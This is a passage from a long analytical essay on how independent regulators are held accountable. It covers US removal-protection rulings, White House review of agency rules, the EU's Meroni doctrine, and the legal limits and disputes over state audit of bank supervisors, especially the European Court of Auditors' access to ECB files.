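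The government had not challenged the for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors. Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent, and would have struck it down if the court had to reach the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the issue lay outside the case and saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to settling so many novel questions on an undeveloped record. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The other three votes for the Federal Reserve exception came from the justices who had rejected the general rule, so the exception could fall if one justice changed sides.

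It is also unclear how much of the Federal Reserve's work the exception covers. Besides setting interest rates, the Federal Reserve supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. That is executive power under the FTC ruling's test. Sotomayor asked what happens when Congress gives a central bank functions that the early banks never had. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists the extent of the Federal Reserve's protected executive power among the open questions.

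There are two good reasons to think that the governors' protection from removal covers bank supervision for now. First, Roberts cited a historian's account of the early banks as a "watchdog" over state banks, and rejected Thomas's view that they had no regulatory role. Second, a president can't remove a governor from supervision alone, so the power to fire one over a bank penalty could also be used to change votes on interest rates. But the majority's central principle was that politics should stay out of monetary policy, and a later court could tell Congress to move supervision to an agency under presidential control. The governors would still be protected, but they would no longer be responsible for closing banks.

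### White House review of independent agencies

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send drafts of significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. Presidents have used OIRA for decades to review rules from ordinary departments. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of banks.

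Besides providing for the review of drafts, the order requires the budget director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and to check the agencies' spending against the president's priorities. Agency heads must consult the White House about their policies, and their staff may not take a legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Under the European Supervisory Authorities' joint criteria, by contrast, supervisors need no government approval for daily operations.

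Still, reviewing rules is the easiest part of political control to defend. A rule applies to a whole industry and the public can read it, so it is much harder to use as a favour to a single bank. A 1993 order also requires agencies to tell the public which changes to a rule they made at OIRA's request. The duty to consult about priorities is more worrying, because priorities determine which firms an agency investigates, and a private conversation about them leaves little for anyone to review.

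### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and is designed like the FTC. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and the law protects them from removal without cause. Sotomayor named it among the agencies that the FTC ruling would probably turn into purely executive bodies, but Trump had taken control of it a year earlier.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reform its licensing. The order said the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the cost of such caution. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, called for staff cuts, and aimed to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It also told the commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

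Defenders of elected control ask for much of this. How much remote risk to accept in return for more electricity is a value choice, and the president made it in a signed public order that voters can judge. The instruction on radiation is harder to defend, because whether small doses cause harm is a scientific question, and the order declared the existing models unsound before the commission had reconsidered them.

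Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029. Voters could judge the order on its content, but Trump gave no cause for the dismissal, so they could not judge his reasons. The remaining commissioners could guess what might get them fired too, and a nervous one may think more is off limits than the president intended.

Licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, months ahead of the original schedule. The order probably explains only part of the speedup, since the review began in 2024 and Congress passed a law that year to speed up licensing. Nobody yet knows whether the faster reviews miss hazards, because the plant isn't running. Politicians can claim the benefit now, while any harm may appear decades later, as when a minister keeps a failing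 bank open.

### Europe's limits on discretion

EU law responds to the democratic worry by limiting what an agency may decide, rather than by making its head easier to dismiss. This limit is known as the Meroni doctrine, after an Italian steel company that challenged the charges it owed under a scrap-metal scheme. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had handed much of the scheme's operation to outside bodies. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's policy choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible.

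The court relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in case C-270/12. EU law had given ESMA, the securities agency, emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. Britain argued that deciding what threatens financial stability involves wide discretion. The court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if a threat crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review its measures at least every three months, and courts could check its decisions.

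The doctrine has also shaped how the EU handles failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for a large bank, but the European Commission must endorse the plan's discretionary parts. In 2024 the European Court of Justice held that this endorsement gives the plan its legal force. A politically accountable institution therefore takes responsibility for the decision, though it normally has only 24 hours to review the plan.

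Under the Meroni doctrine, an agency gets more independence in return for less discretion. This is a reasonable bargain, but lawmakers can write narrow conditions only for dangers they understand well. The condition in the ESMA case, "a threat to financial stability", was broad, and the court relied heavily on procedural limits to make up for that. In a field with few settled standards, lawmakers would have to either give the agency vague criteria or leave it unable to respond to anything new.

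### Control without dismissal at will

Supporters of independence reply that voters can control a regulator through legislation, published directions and appointments, so politicians don't need the power to dismiss its head at will.

Congress can change a regulator's priorities without removing its officials. The ADVANCE Act, the 2024 law on nuclear licensing, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Trump's order made much the same value choice, but the Act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and required no dismissals. Legislation is slow, however, and few questions about regulation attract that much agreement.

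Published directions are quicker. In Britain, the Treasury must send the main financial regulators a public letter about the government's economic policy at least once in each parliament, and the regulators must take it into account. On this model, a finance minister could tell the supervisor to give more weight to regional jobs in every case, but not to spare a particular bank. The minister would then have to defend the general policy, including to depositors who might not want a supervisor that goes easy on failing banks. Allowing such directions means giving up the strictest form of the no-instruction rule. In its 2021 energy ruling, for example, the European Court of Justice barred the German government from setting even general rules on how to calculate network charges.

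Appointments give a president more control than the argument for dismissal power suggests. If terms expire evenly, a president fills about three of the FTC's five seats in four years and four of the NRC's five, but only two of the seven at the Federal Reserve, where governors serve 14-year terms. When Trump fired the FTC's Democrats, the commission was split two to two and his nominee for the fifth seat was already before the Senate. Confirming that nominee would have given Republicans a majority without any dismissals. The firings removed the dissenting minority and showed the remaining commissioners that they could be fired too.

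This reply is convincing on coercion and value choices. Laws and appointments connect the regulator to voters, and a published direction shows the trade-off a politician has made, which a dismissal without reasons does not. The reply is less complete on blame. The old FTC law allowed a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency or neglect, so incompetence was never protected. But an honest, capable official whose judgement most voters reject could stay for years, and a general direction might not cover the decision that angered them. This is a real drawback, but it seems smaller than the drawback of dismissal at will, because a president who can fire a regulator over general policy can also fire them over a decision about one bank, without ever having to say which was the reason.

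American lawmakers can no longer choose this arrangement for most agencies, though some hope to get around the ruling with private boards. The Congressional Research Service lists other options Congress still has, including stricter procedures, minimum attendance at votes and supermajority requirements. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would force the president's appointees to win over at least one member of the other party. It would also let the minority block action, so it would suit a bank supervisor poorly, since a failing bank has to be closed over a weekend.

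## The case for exempting supervisory decisions from state audit

Many countries limit what the state auditor may examine at a financial regulator. These limits, known as audit exemptions, range from a ban on auditing the regulator at all to a ban on criticising the decisions of a few committees. The main reasons for limiting ministers' power over supervisors don't obviously apply to auditors, who can't order a supervisor to keep a bank open, usually review decisions after they are made, and don't stand for election. Central banks and supervisors defend the exemptions with several arguments, most of which justify some exemption, but not the broadest ones.

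### Exempting a whole body or a kind of audit

Finland has one of the bluntest exemptions. Finlex's *Lag om statens revisionsverk* (2000), the Swedish text of the law on Finland's state auditor as enacted, puts parliament's own finances, the funds parliament guarantees, the Bank of Finland and the social insurance institution outside the auditor's tasks. Because the Financial Supervisory Authority is administratively part of the Bank of Finland, the National Audit Office of Finland has no right to audit it, although that passage doesn't mention bank supervision. When the office joined auditors from four other countries and the EU to examine the supervision of small and medium-sized banks, it addressed only questions it could answer from public sources. If parliament made the supervisor a separate body, this exemption would presumably no longer apply, although the supervisor's decisions would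 be just as sensitive.

The ECB has a narrower exemption. Under Article 27 of its statute, independent external auditors check its accounts. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's state auditor, can generally examine whether EU bodies spend money lawfully and manage it soundly, but Article 27.2 limits its audits of the ECB to "the operational efficiency of the management".

This limit came from a decision to widen audit. In November 1991, negotiators were planning to have only external accountants audit the European Monetary Institute, the ECB's forerunner. The British delegate objected that accountants check whether the books are reliable and the transactions legal, but ordinary people also want to know whether the money is well spent. The others agreed to let the Court of Auditors examine operational efficiency, provided it stayed out of monetary policy, and they used the same approach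 for the ECB.

Two decades later the EU made the ECB a bank supervisor. *External Audit Arrangements at Central Banks* (Arda, Gororo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same limit now applies to its supervisory work. The negotiators wanted to keep auditors away from interest rates, but the limit therefore also restricts audits of how the ECB deals with individual banks. The extent of the restriction is unclear because "operational efficiency" can be interpreted narrowly or broadly. In the mid-2000s the Court of Auditors used the phrase to examine the ECB's new building, budgeting and computer projects. In 2018 the court used it to examine whether the ECB's supervisory methods efficiently identified and responded to a serious deterioration in a bank's finances. The two institutions have argued for years about what the phrase covers.

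Germany and Luxembourg limited state audit of their financial supervisors to how they managed money. Before November 2013, when the law giving the ECB its supervisory role took effect, Germany's state auditor could check whether the financial regulator, BaFin, followed the rules and principles of budgetary and financial management. In 2009 it audited BaFin's procurement and contracts. It could not assess how well BaFin supervised banks. Luxembourg's state auditor could check whether the supervisor used its public funding properly, but could not carry out performance audits. A mandate tied to public funding also shrinks as levies on banks replace public money.

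Read literally, these laws place almost opposite limits on auditors. The European Court of Auditors may examine whether the ECB assigns its examiners efficiently, but not whether it followed the law when it withdrew a bank's licence. Luxembourg's auditor could look for unlawful spending but not for inefficient supervision. A regulator can therefore be subject to efficiency audits but exempt from compliance audits, or the reverse, and in either case it can truthfully say that the state auditor audits it.

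None of these laws expressly exempts a regulator from compliance audit. The closest is the State Audit Office of Croatia's *State Audit Office Act*, which defines compliance audit and limits it, at the Croatian National Bank, to operating costs in administration, procurement, property and equipment. Performance audit has the same limits. The auditor may not assess how the national bank fulfils its legal tasks, which include supervising banks. If the national bank closed a bank, the auditor could check whether it had bought its examiners' equipment lawfully, but not whether it had grounds for the closure. The national bank need only explain why it rejects the auditor's recommendations, while other bodies must submit, within 60 days, a plan for carrying them out.

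### Exempting a function or the merits of a decision

American law exempts monetary policy but not bank supervision. Under section 714 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, must audit the Federal Reserve but may not examine four areas:

- transactions with foreign central banks, foreign governments and international public lenders
- deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy
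- transactions directed by the committee that sets interest rates
- internal discussions about any of these.

When it audits supervision, the GAO can see all the Federal Reserve's records, including samples of its reports on individual banks and the examiners' working papers. But it needs the supervising agency's written consent to inspect an open bank directly, and it may not publicly identify open banks.

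After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the GAO new powers to audit emergency lending. For lending programmes open to many firms, the GAO may consider only listed questions, such as whether the collateral protects taxpayers and whether the programme improperly favours some borrowers. The law has no such list for the rescue of a single company. The House passed the *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2014*, which would have ordered a full audit regardless of section 714, but the bill never became law.

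In February 2014 the MP Geoffrey Clifton-Brown (2014) asked in the House of Commons why Britain kept the state auditor away from the Bank of England. Two years later Parliament amended the *Bank of England Act 1998* (1998) to let the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively the Bank uses its resources. These examinations may cover any of the Bank's functions, but not the merits of its policy objectives or of policy decisions by its committees for monetary policy, financial stability and bank regulation. The auditor can therefore check how the Bank reached a decision (a process review) but not whether the decision was right (a merits review).

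The Act protects "policy decisions", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers decisions on individual banks. The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding between the National Audit Office and the Bank* covers these in looser terms. The auditor does not expect to second-guess the Bank's experts and will "not usually" examine the merits of individual supervisory decisions. It can still request the files and examine whether the Bank has enough capable staff to support its policy committees. If the Bank thinks an examination goes beyond what the auditor may review, the two sides exchange letters, which either may publish, and the auditor decides whether to go ahead.

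The British bar has an exception for resolution, the process of winding up or restructuring a failing bank. Once the Bank of England has used its resolution powers on a firm, the auditor may examine the merits of the resolution policy decisions behind it. This seems sensible, since resolution can be drastic and expensive. But if the Bank considers resolving a failing bank and decides against it, the auditor will usually not examine that decision. The rules therefore give inaction the most protection, even though the case for independence starts from the fear that failing banks stay open too long.

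The Treasury has a separate power to appoint an independent person to review the Bank of England's efficiency as a bank regulator, under a provision reproduced by Better Regulation. The reviewer may not question the Bank's general policy or principles, but the provision does not expressly protect individual decisions. This power should trouble anyone worried about political pressure more than the auditor's does, because a government department chooses the reviewer and can limit the review to particular functions.

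| What the law shuts out | Example | What the state auditor can still examine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole body | Finland: the Bank of Finland, including the bank supervisor within it | Questions that public sources can answer |
| One function | United States: the Federal Reserve's monetary policy and foreign transactions | Bank supervision, including samples of examination reports |
| Every core function | Croatia: all of the national bank's legal tasks | Administration, procurement, property and equipment |
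| Performance audit | Germany and Luxembourg before November 2013 | Budget rules and the lawful use of funds |
| Everything except efficiency audit | ECB | Operational efficiency of management |
| The merits of decisions | United Kingdom: policy decisions of the Bank of England's main committees | Economy, efficiency and effectiveness in the use of resources |
| Certain documents | United Kingdom: files the law forbids the Bank of England to share and, ordinarily, its legal advice | Redacted, anonymised or summarised versions where possible |

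### Nineteen countries before the ECB took over

Before November 2013, the nineteen countries that would make up the euro area by 2015 had widely differing laws on state audit of bank supervision. Belgium, Finland, Greece, Italy and Slovakia gave their state auditors no mandate over it. France, Germany and Luxembourg allowed audits of finances and legal compliance but not of supervisory performance. The auditors of Austria and Cyprus could examine roughly what the European Court of Auditors may examine at the ECB. Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal permitted performance audits of supervision. Spain probably did too, while Slovenia's laws were unclear.

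So at least eight of the nineteen had no performance audit of bank supervision, including the euro area's three largest economies. The EBA's 2021 survey is consistent with this. The vast majority of authorities that replied said a court of auditors had control over their annual accounts, but none of the bank supervisors in the five countries without a mandate said this. The high overall figure also doesn't show that supervision itself is audited, because an auditor can control a supervisor's accounts without opening a file about a bank.

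A broad mandate does not guarantee an audit. Latvia's auditor carried out performance audits of other public bodies but not of the financial supervisor. The Dutch auditor used its powers in 2016 and 2017 to examine the supervision of small and medium-sized banks. Among other things, it recommended that the supervisor explain to these banks why it set them higher requirements than large banks faced, but it did not substitute requirements of its own.

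### Whether legislators intended the exemptions

Supervisors may have inherited their exemptions from central banks by accident. Finland fits this explanation well, since its supervisor is exempt because of its place in the administration. Alternatively, legislators may have deliberately shielded supervision from performance audits because they valued supervisory independence. If so, an auditor who complains of a gap is asking legislators to reverse that decision.

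The laws give mixed support to this second explanation. Belgium excluded bank supervision from the areas in which the finance minister may oppose the central bank's actions, so its legislators had clearly considered supervision a separate task. The supervisors in Germany and Luxembourg stood outside their central banks, so they could not have inherited an exemption from them. But in both countries the limits on audit came largely from general audit law, which suggests they reflect a view about what state auditors should do rather than a decision about banks.

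Lithuania and Portugal exempted only central bank tasks under the European system from state audit and left supervision open to it, so their legislators could evidently tell monetary policy from supervision. If another country's law does not mention its supervisor, that is only weak evidence of a deliberate choice. Even a deliberate exemption needs a good reason, and legislators sometimes reconsider. In 2017 Slovenia let its state auditor assess the correctness and efficiency of earlier supervision that had led to spending from the national budget. Together with the British exception for resolution and the American one for single-company rescues, this suggests that politicians accept limits on audit more easily before a bank rescue than after one.

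### Hindsight and instructions

The most important argument for an exemption is that an auditor's criticism can have the effect of an instruction. The ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026) sets conditions for any state audit of an EU country's central bank. The law must define the audit's scope clearly, and the auditor must be non-political, respect the ban on instructions and not interfere with the bank's tasks under the European System of Central Banks. Arda and colleagues, writing for the IMF, would similarly let state auditors examine a central bank's accounts or the efficiency of its management, but not the effectiveness of its policies, to shield it from political and other outside pressure. They add that this protection must be weighed against the need for accountability.

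Suppose a supervisor is watching ten troubled banks. Each would cost the public €4 billion to close now or €10 billion if it collapsed later. Each has only a 30% chance of collapse, so waiting costs an average of €3 billion per bank and is the right choice. About three of the banks then collapse. The auditor, who can choose what to examine, naturally picks those three and finds that the supervisor lost €30 billion when closing them early would have cost €12 billion.

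Every figure in that audit is accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which three banks would fail, and closing all ten would have cost €40 billion. If the criticism leads the supervisor to close every such bank in future, the public will pay €10 billion more for each group of ten. The audit will then have the same effect as a rule to close any bank with a 30% chance of collapse, even though the auditor has given no order. The auditor's pressure on the supervisor is opposite to a minister's, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

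This is a good argument only against reviewing the merits of decisions with hindsight. An auditor who studied all ten files, using only what the supervisor knew at the time, would find that waiting was reasonable. The argument doesn't justify preventing the auditor from discovering that nobody read an examiner's memo for two years.

Some limit on compliance audit is justified. If the law lets a supervisor close a bank that is likely to endanger depositors, an auditor can't check whether the legal grounds existed without repeating the supervisor's forecast. But the auditor needs no knowledge of banking to check whether the right committee signed the order.

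The ECB takes a stronger position on legality. It holds that, for tasks under the European system, only independent courts may censor a central bank's decisions on legal grounds, because nobody may reassess those tasks at the political level. This could rule out most compliance audits of those tasks if it applies to auditors. But a competent state auditor isn't a political body, and a critical report doesn't annul the bank's decisions. It is also doubtful that the principle extends to supervision. According to the National Audit Office of Finland, Yves Mersch, then a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in 2017 that the treaty's independence guarantee should not apply to the ECB's supervisory tasks, since they rest on ordinary EU legislation.

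The Federal Reserve also wants auditors kept away from policy because, as the St. Louis Fed's *Is the Fed Audited?* explains, there are no clear-cut standards for auditing policy decisions as there are for financial statements. This is true of a decision about when to close a bank, but much less true of the work that precedes it, because the Basel Committee has published detailed criteria for a supervisor's powers, staffing and methods that an auditor could use. So the lack of standards, too, is an argument only against merits review, and it would weaken if better standards emerged.

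### Confidential files and cautious examiners

Supervisors also worry that a leak from an audit could start a bank run, and the Bank of England warns that even inadvertent disclosure of market-sensitive information could do great damage. This is a strong reason to stop auditors from publishing a bank's name, but a weaker reason to stop them from reading the file.

Several countries give auditors access to confidential information while limiting its disclosure, as American law does for the GAO. In Croatia, auditors must keep the central bank's secrets as though they worked there, even after leaving the audit office. The Bank of England can provide anonymised files or let the auditor read files on its premises. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and American law doesn't stop the GAO from sharing bank information from its ordinary audits with congressional committees. These risks justify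 a small audit team and tighter rules on disclosure. They would justify a full exemption only if no such rules could work. Legislators should be wary of restricting access to documents instead, because an auditor who may examine supervision but can't see the files is in much the same position as Finland's auditor.

A related fear is that audits make examiners defensive. An examiner who expects an auditor to read a memo might describe every loan as doubtful to avoid blame for any later failure. Managers would then struggle to spot the loans that really are going bad. Another examiner might telephone a colleague instead of writing a memo, leaving no record to check.

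Both reactions are plausible, but this argument about incentives needs evidence. Researchers could compare examiners' files from before and after Britain opened the Bank of England to the auditor in 2016. American law has given the GAO access to samples of examination reports since 1978, so access and candid examination can't be wholly incompatible. Fear of blame is in any case a reason to protect individuals and their honest judgements, and a full exemption would also protect an examiner who wrote no memo at all. The British memorandum already gives individuals some protection by keeping employees below director level anonymous unless they consent to being named.

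### Whether auditors are needed at all

State auditors may also lack the skills to audit supervisory decisions. Arda and colleagues note that these auditors mostly audit ordinary government agencies and often struggle with the complexity of a central bank. Only 23 of the 170 central banks they reviewed had a law naming the state auditor as the auditor of the accounts. Supervision may be even harder to audit than the accounts. But a state auditor can hire specialists, as Croatian law expressly allows, and an auditor permanently barred from examining supervision has little reason to learn about it.

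The remaining argument is that courts and parliaments already review supervisors. Only this argument could justify a full exemption on its own, because a state audit would add cost and delay without any benefit if others were already checking supervisors' spending, legality and performance. The EBA found that national rules in every country it surveyed make supervisors' decisions subject to the courts, and 40 of the 82 authorities said they were accountable to a parliament. Finland's supervisor reported oversight by a specialised parliamentary body, which may partly explain why Finnish legislators saw no need for the state auditor as well.

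But a court has to wait for someone to sue. The owners of a closed bank have good reason to sue, while the owners of a failing bank that stays open do not. Its depositors might object if they knew what the examiners had found, but those findings are confidential. A parliamentary committee can question the head of the supervisor, but if it hasn't seen the files, it won't know to ask about problems such as an unread memo.

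## The auditors' case against the exemption

A state auditor could find the unread memo without a lawsuit or a tip-off, because auditors choose a sample of files and read them. But auditors lose this advantage over courts and parliamentary committees if the supervisor can withhold files. From 2016 to 2019, the European Court of Auditors and the ECB openly disputed which files the auditors could see.

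### Public money, self-reports and the choice of evidence

The auditors' first argument is that bank failures put public money at risk. *EU auditors demand access to European Central Bank documents* (Rensch, 2019) reports that Klaus-Heiner Lehne, then president of the European Court of Auditors, wanted full powers to audit the ECB's supervision of banks because of "the high risks to public funds from banking failures". He added that the court did not want to audit monetary policy.

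An auditor who may check only a bank supervisor's accounts is examining much less money than governments can spend when banks fail. The ECB's administrative spending on supervision was €577.5 million in 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023), and the ECB charges banks a fee for it. After 2008, governments supported failing institutions with hundreds of billions of euros, according to the Task Force on European Banking Union, in which the state auditors of Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands jointly examined bank supervision in 2017.

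In some countries, whether the state auditor can audit a financial supervisor depends on who funds the supervisor. Latvia's state auditor said in 2012 that it could not audit the country's financial supervisor because the industry funded the supervisor, according to *Access of Supreme Audit Institutions to the main financial supervisors*, by the Working Group on Public Audit Deficits. This rule makes little sense because taxpayers may have to pay for a supervisor's mistakes, and a bank failure costs them the same regardless of who funds the supervisor.

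The auditors also argue that a supervisor's account of its own work is not independent evidence. The heads of the German and Dutch audit offices wrote in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Risky gap in the control of European banking supervision* that "self-reporting alone is not enough". They pointed to three Italian banks that needed public support and a Spanish bank that Santander took over after the ECB judged it failing or likely to fail. All four had earlier passed stress tests, one with reservations.

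These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The ECB supervised 129 large banks at the time, and picking out the four that got into trouble relies on hindsight, which is what supervisors fear from auditors. A bank can pass a sound test in 2014 and still fail in 2017. But the auditors' argument doesn't depend on the examples, because readers can't distinguish a supervisor's honest report on itself from a flattering one.

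Supervisors may also have no findings about their own effectiveness to report. Auditors in Cyprus, Germany and the Netherlands looked at how supervisors dealt with small and medium-sized banks in practice. All three supervisors tracked whether banks obeyed their orders, but none assessed whether its supervision of each bank had been effective.

The auditors' remaining argument is that the body under audit must not choose the evidence. A supervisor embarrassed by an unread memo could decide that the memo was irrelevant to the audit. The European Parliament agreed, and called it "unacceptable from an accountability point of view" for the ECB to decide which documents auditors would see.

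This is the strongest of the three arguments, but an auditor that alone decides which documents are necessary can widen its own mandate by asking for more of them. Britain's exchange of publishable letters, which leaves the final decision to the auditor, deals with this risk reasonably well.

### From the 2015 warning to the 2018 audit

The dispute began as a legal argument, before the auditors had asked the ECB for anything. In June 2015 the heads of the EU's state auditors warned that an "audit gap" had emerged, meaning an area of public activity that no state auditor has both the mandate and the documents to examine. Several national auditors had been able to examine the supervision of large banks in their countries. But the ECB had taken over that supervision, and the European Court of Auditors could examine only how efficiently the ECB was managed.

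The Eurogroup of euro area finance ministers replied in December 2015 that the new system had not created a gap as such. The ECB's statute already gave the court only limited rights, and the EU had merely extended these to supervision. The ministers admitted that some countries audited supervision in more depth. They gave a fair account of where the limit came from but no reason to keep it.

The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) was the court's first examination of how the ECB had set up its banking supervision. The court reported that the ECB supplied very little of the information needed to assess how efficiently it supervised banks.

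| What the auditors wanted to examine | What the ECB gave them | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| How long decisions took | Tables of dates, without the papers behind them | Whether delays came from the procedure or from difficult cases |
| Meetings of the Supervisory Board | No minutes | Whether the meetings were efficient |
| The yearly review of each bank | Two extracts, about 42 pages in all, from a 346-page manual, and no bank files | Whether the data that banks had to report affected their risk scores |
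| Inspections at banks | A 60-page chapter on method, without annexes that reportedly ran to 1,000 pages, and no inspection reports | Whether any stage of an inspection worked properly |

The auditors could still reach conclusions about the ECB's organisation. The ECB had started on time and hired qualified people, but it had used a crude method to estimate its staffing needs and depended heavily on staff chosen and paid by national authorities. In most cases, a supervisor from the bank's home or host country led the inspection.

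The auditors also found that the ECB's internal audit department spent only 15% of its time on supervision in 2015. The department had given the yearly review of banks and the management of banking crises the highest risk scores of any supervisory subject, yet had scheduled audits of both for 2017 or 2018. The ECB explained that these processes were still under development. As a result, two years after the ECB became a supervisor, neither its internal nor its external auditors had examined the yearly review, which was central to its supervisory work. A quality assurance unit checked supervisors' work, but it belonged to the supervisory side of the ECB.

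The ECB denied obstructing anyone. It said it had handed over everything within the court's mandate, and that items such as board minutes and decisions on individual banks did not concern the efficiency of its management. This reading is possible if "management" means budgets, buildings and recruitment. It is harder to reconcile with the decision to withhold most of the manual, which set out how supervisors were supposed to work. It was also impossible to tell from a table of dates whether a five-month decision was slow.

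Secrecy may have hurt the ECB itself. Of the 69 banks that answered the court's questionnaire, three complained that the ECB had wrongly denied them a hearing. Two of the three were referring to stress tests that ended before the ECB took over supervision. The complaints may have been baseless, but the auditors published them without being able to check them against the files.

In October 2017 the European Commission acknowledged that the court's mandate was narrower than those of some national auditors, but it considered the ECB's accountability effective overall. It suggested that the court and the ECB agree on how to share information. The five national auditors published their joint report soon afterwards. They considered such an agreement a useful first step but also wanted legislators to clarify the mandate.

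The court's next audit, in January 2018, covered how the ECB handles banks in crisis. The auditors found flaws in the ECB's crisis framework and "signs of inefficient implementation", according to Bloomberg's *ECB Bank-Crisis Management Needs Improvement, Auditors Find*. But the ECB again refused them documents, and they could not carry out the work they had planned or fully examine how the ECB had applied its procedures to real banks.

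The ECB accepted six of the eight recommendations. Its spokesperson complained that the auditors had not fully considered guidance from September 2017 (Euronews, *Flaws remain in euro zone banking oversight*, 2018). An auditor who relies on written procedures is particularly open to this objection, because the ECB can always have a newer version.

### The letter and the memorandum

On 14 January 2019 the court wrote to the European Parliament about the dispute, describing three cases in which the ECB had denied it important information, as Genicot reported in *ECB’s opacity restricts control of banking supervision tasks*. The court asked Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to support its access rights and, if necessary, to amend the regulation on ECB supervision so that the court could see any document it considered useful. The ECB had cited its confidentiality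 requirements, but now said it was open to cooperating.

The two institutions reached an agreement that August and scheduled its signature for October, so legislators did not have to act. The memorandum allows the court to "seek and obtain" all the documents it needs to audit ECB supervision, according to the European Central Bank's *ECB and ECA agree Memorandum of Understanding* (2019). Auditors use a controlled environment at the ECB to read sensitive files about individual banks. The memorandum does not cover monetary policy or change the court's mandate.

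The ECB agreed to open its bank files under the same treaty wording it had used to keep them closed. Its legal objection may never have been as firm as it sounded. More charitably, the ECB may have mainly feared leaks, and reading rooms dealt with that fear. Either way, a full exemption had not been necessary.

However, an agreement between two institutions is less secure than a law. The court can examine bank files because the ECB accepts that the court needs them. Future ECB leaders could return to the narrower reading of "operational efficiency", perhaps during a crisis, when the files would matter most.

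### What the 2023 audit found

In May 2023 the court published an audit of how the ECB supervises credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. Mihails Kozlovs, the court member responsible for the audit, told Bufacchi (2023), *Kozlovs (Eca)*, that it was the first full report produced with the ECB's cooperation. The auditors studied the 2021 review cycle and a sample of ten banks with many non-performing loans, which borrowers have largely stopped repaying.

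After each yearly review, the ECB can require a bank to hold extra capital against its risks. It had set ranges for these requirements in advance, higher for riskier banks. The auditors expected the riskiest banks to be near the top of their range, but the ECB had put them near the bottom or even below the minimum. The auditors also found that the ECB had not used its other powers rigorously enough on banks with persistently weak controls. Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB’s management of bank credit risk* (2023) adds that the ECB took too long over capital decisions.

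In 2016 the court could hardly begin an audit of this kind, so the memorandum succeeded in improving its access. Lawmakers made supervisors independent of ministers because ministers are too patient with weak banks, but in this case an independent supervisor appeared to be making the same mistake. Under a full exemption, only the supervisor would have known how its requirements compared with its own ranges.

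It is less clear that the ECB was wrong. Kozlovs acknowledged that some weak banks would not have had enough capital to meet a higher requirement. Imposing one anyway may cause a struggling bank to fail. In *ECB's comments to Special report* (2023), the ECB argued that the fall in non-performing loans showed its approach to them was the most efficient and effective. Kozlovs replied that other factors had contributed to the fall, and that the full result of the ECB's policy on older bad loans would not be known until 2026.

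This audit came close to a merits review, since "not high enough" is a judgement on the decisions themselves. It stopped short of one because the auditors measured the ECB against its own ranges and did not calculate the right amount of capital for any bank. Kozlovs said he was not against considering a bank's particular situation, but that the ECB must explain itself when it does. An auditor can reasonably demand that explanation without knowing more about banking than the supervisor does.

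The ECB rejected the auditors' recommendation to give its Supervisory Board full power over staffing, saying the board already had that power. Kozlovs disputed this, and noted that 9 of 22 national authorities had failed to supply the staff needed for some priority work. EU finance ministers took note of the audit that November, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors’ Special Report 12/2023* (2023), but nobody could order the ECB to follow the recommendations.

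### Smaller banks and the second gap

The memorandum did not help national auditors, who still audit the supervision of smaller banks. National authorities carry out this supervision under the ECB's oversight, and the five auditors in the Task Force claimed that a second audit gap was opening there. At least ten state auditors in the euro area had little or no mandate to audit it, or had trouble using the mandate they had. For auditors with a mandate, ECB secrecy rules covered more and more of the documents they needed.

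Auditors in several countries had trouble obtaining or evaluating the ECB's supervisory manual. The Dutch supervisor used the manual's methods for small banks, but the Dutch auditor could see only pages irrelevant to the audit. The auditor wrote to the ECB directly and got no answer. In Cyprus the auditor received some sections and then had to give them back. Austria's auditor obtained the manual but had no mandate to evaluate it, because the ECB had written it.

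The exemption could also grow without new legislation, because an auditor's access could depend on where a file was stored. The Dutch supervisor had begun loading its records on small banks into the ECB's information system, although the ECB did not yet require this. The Dutch auditor had a legal right to audit those records but no access to the system. The Task Force expected the ECB to require all national authorities to use the system from 2019 or 2020, and feared that auditors would then lose access to the records altogether.

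This outcome was avoidable under the secrecy rules, which let a supervisor's management share documents at the lowest level of restriction if there was a business reason. EU law also lets countries authorise supervisors to disclose information to state auditors. Some national supervisors still required long approval procedures or refused outright. The Task Force therefore asked them to authorise disclosure, which would be much easier than amending a treaty.

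### Whether national auditors had a mandate to lose

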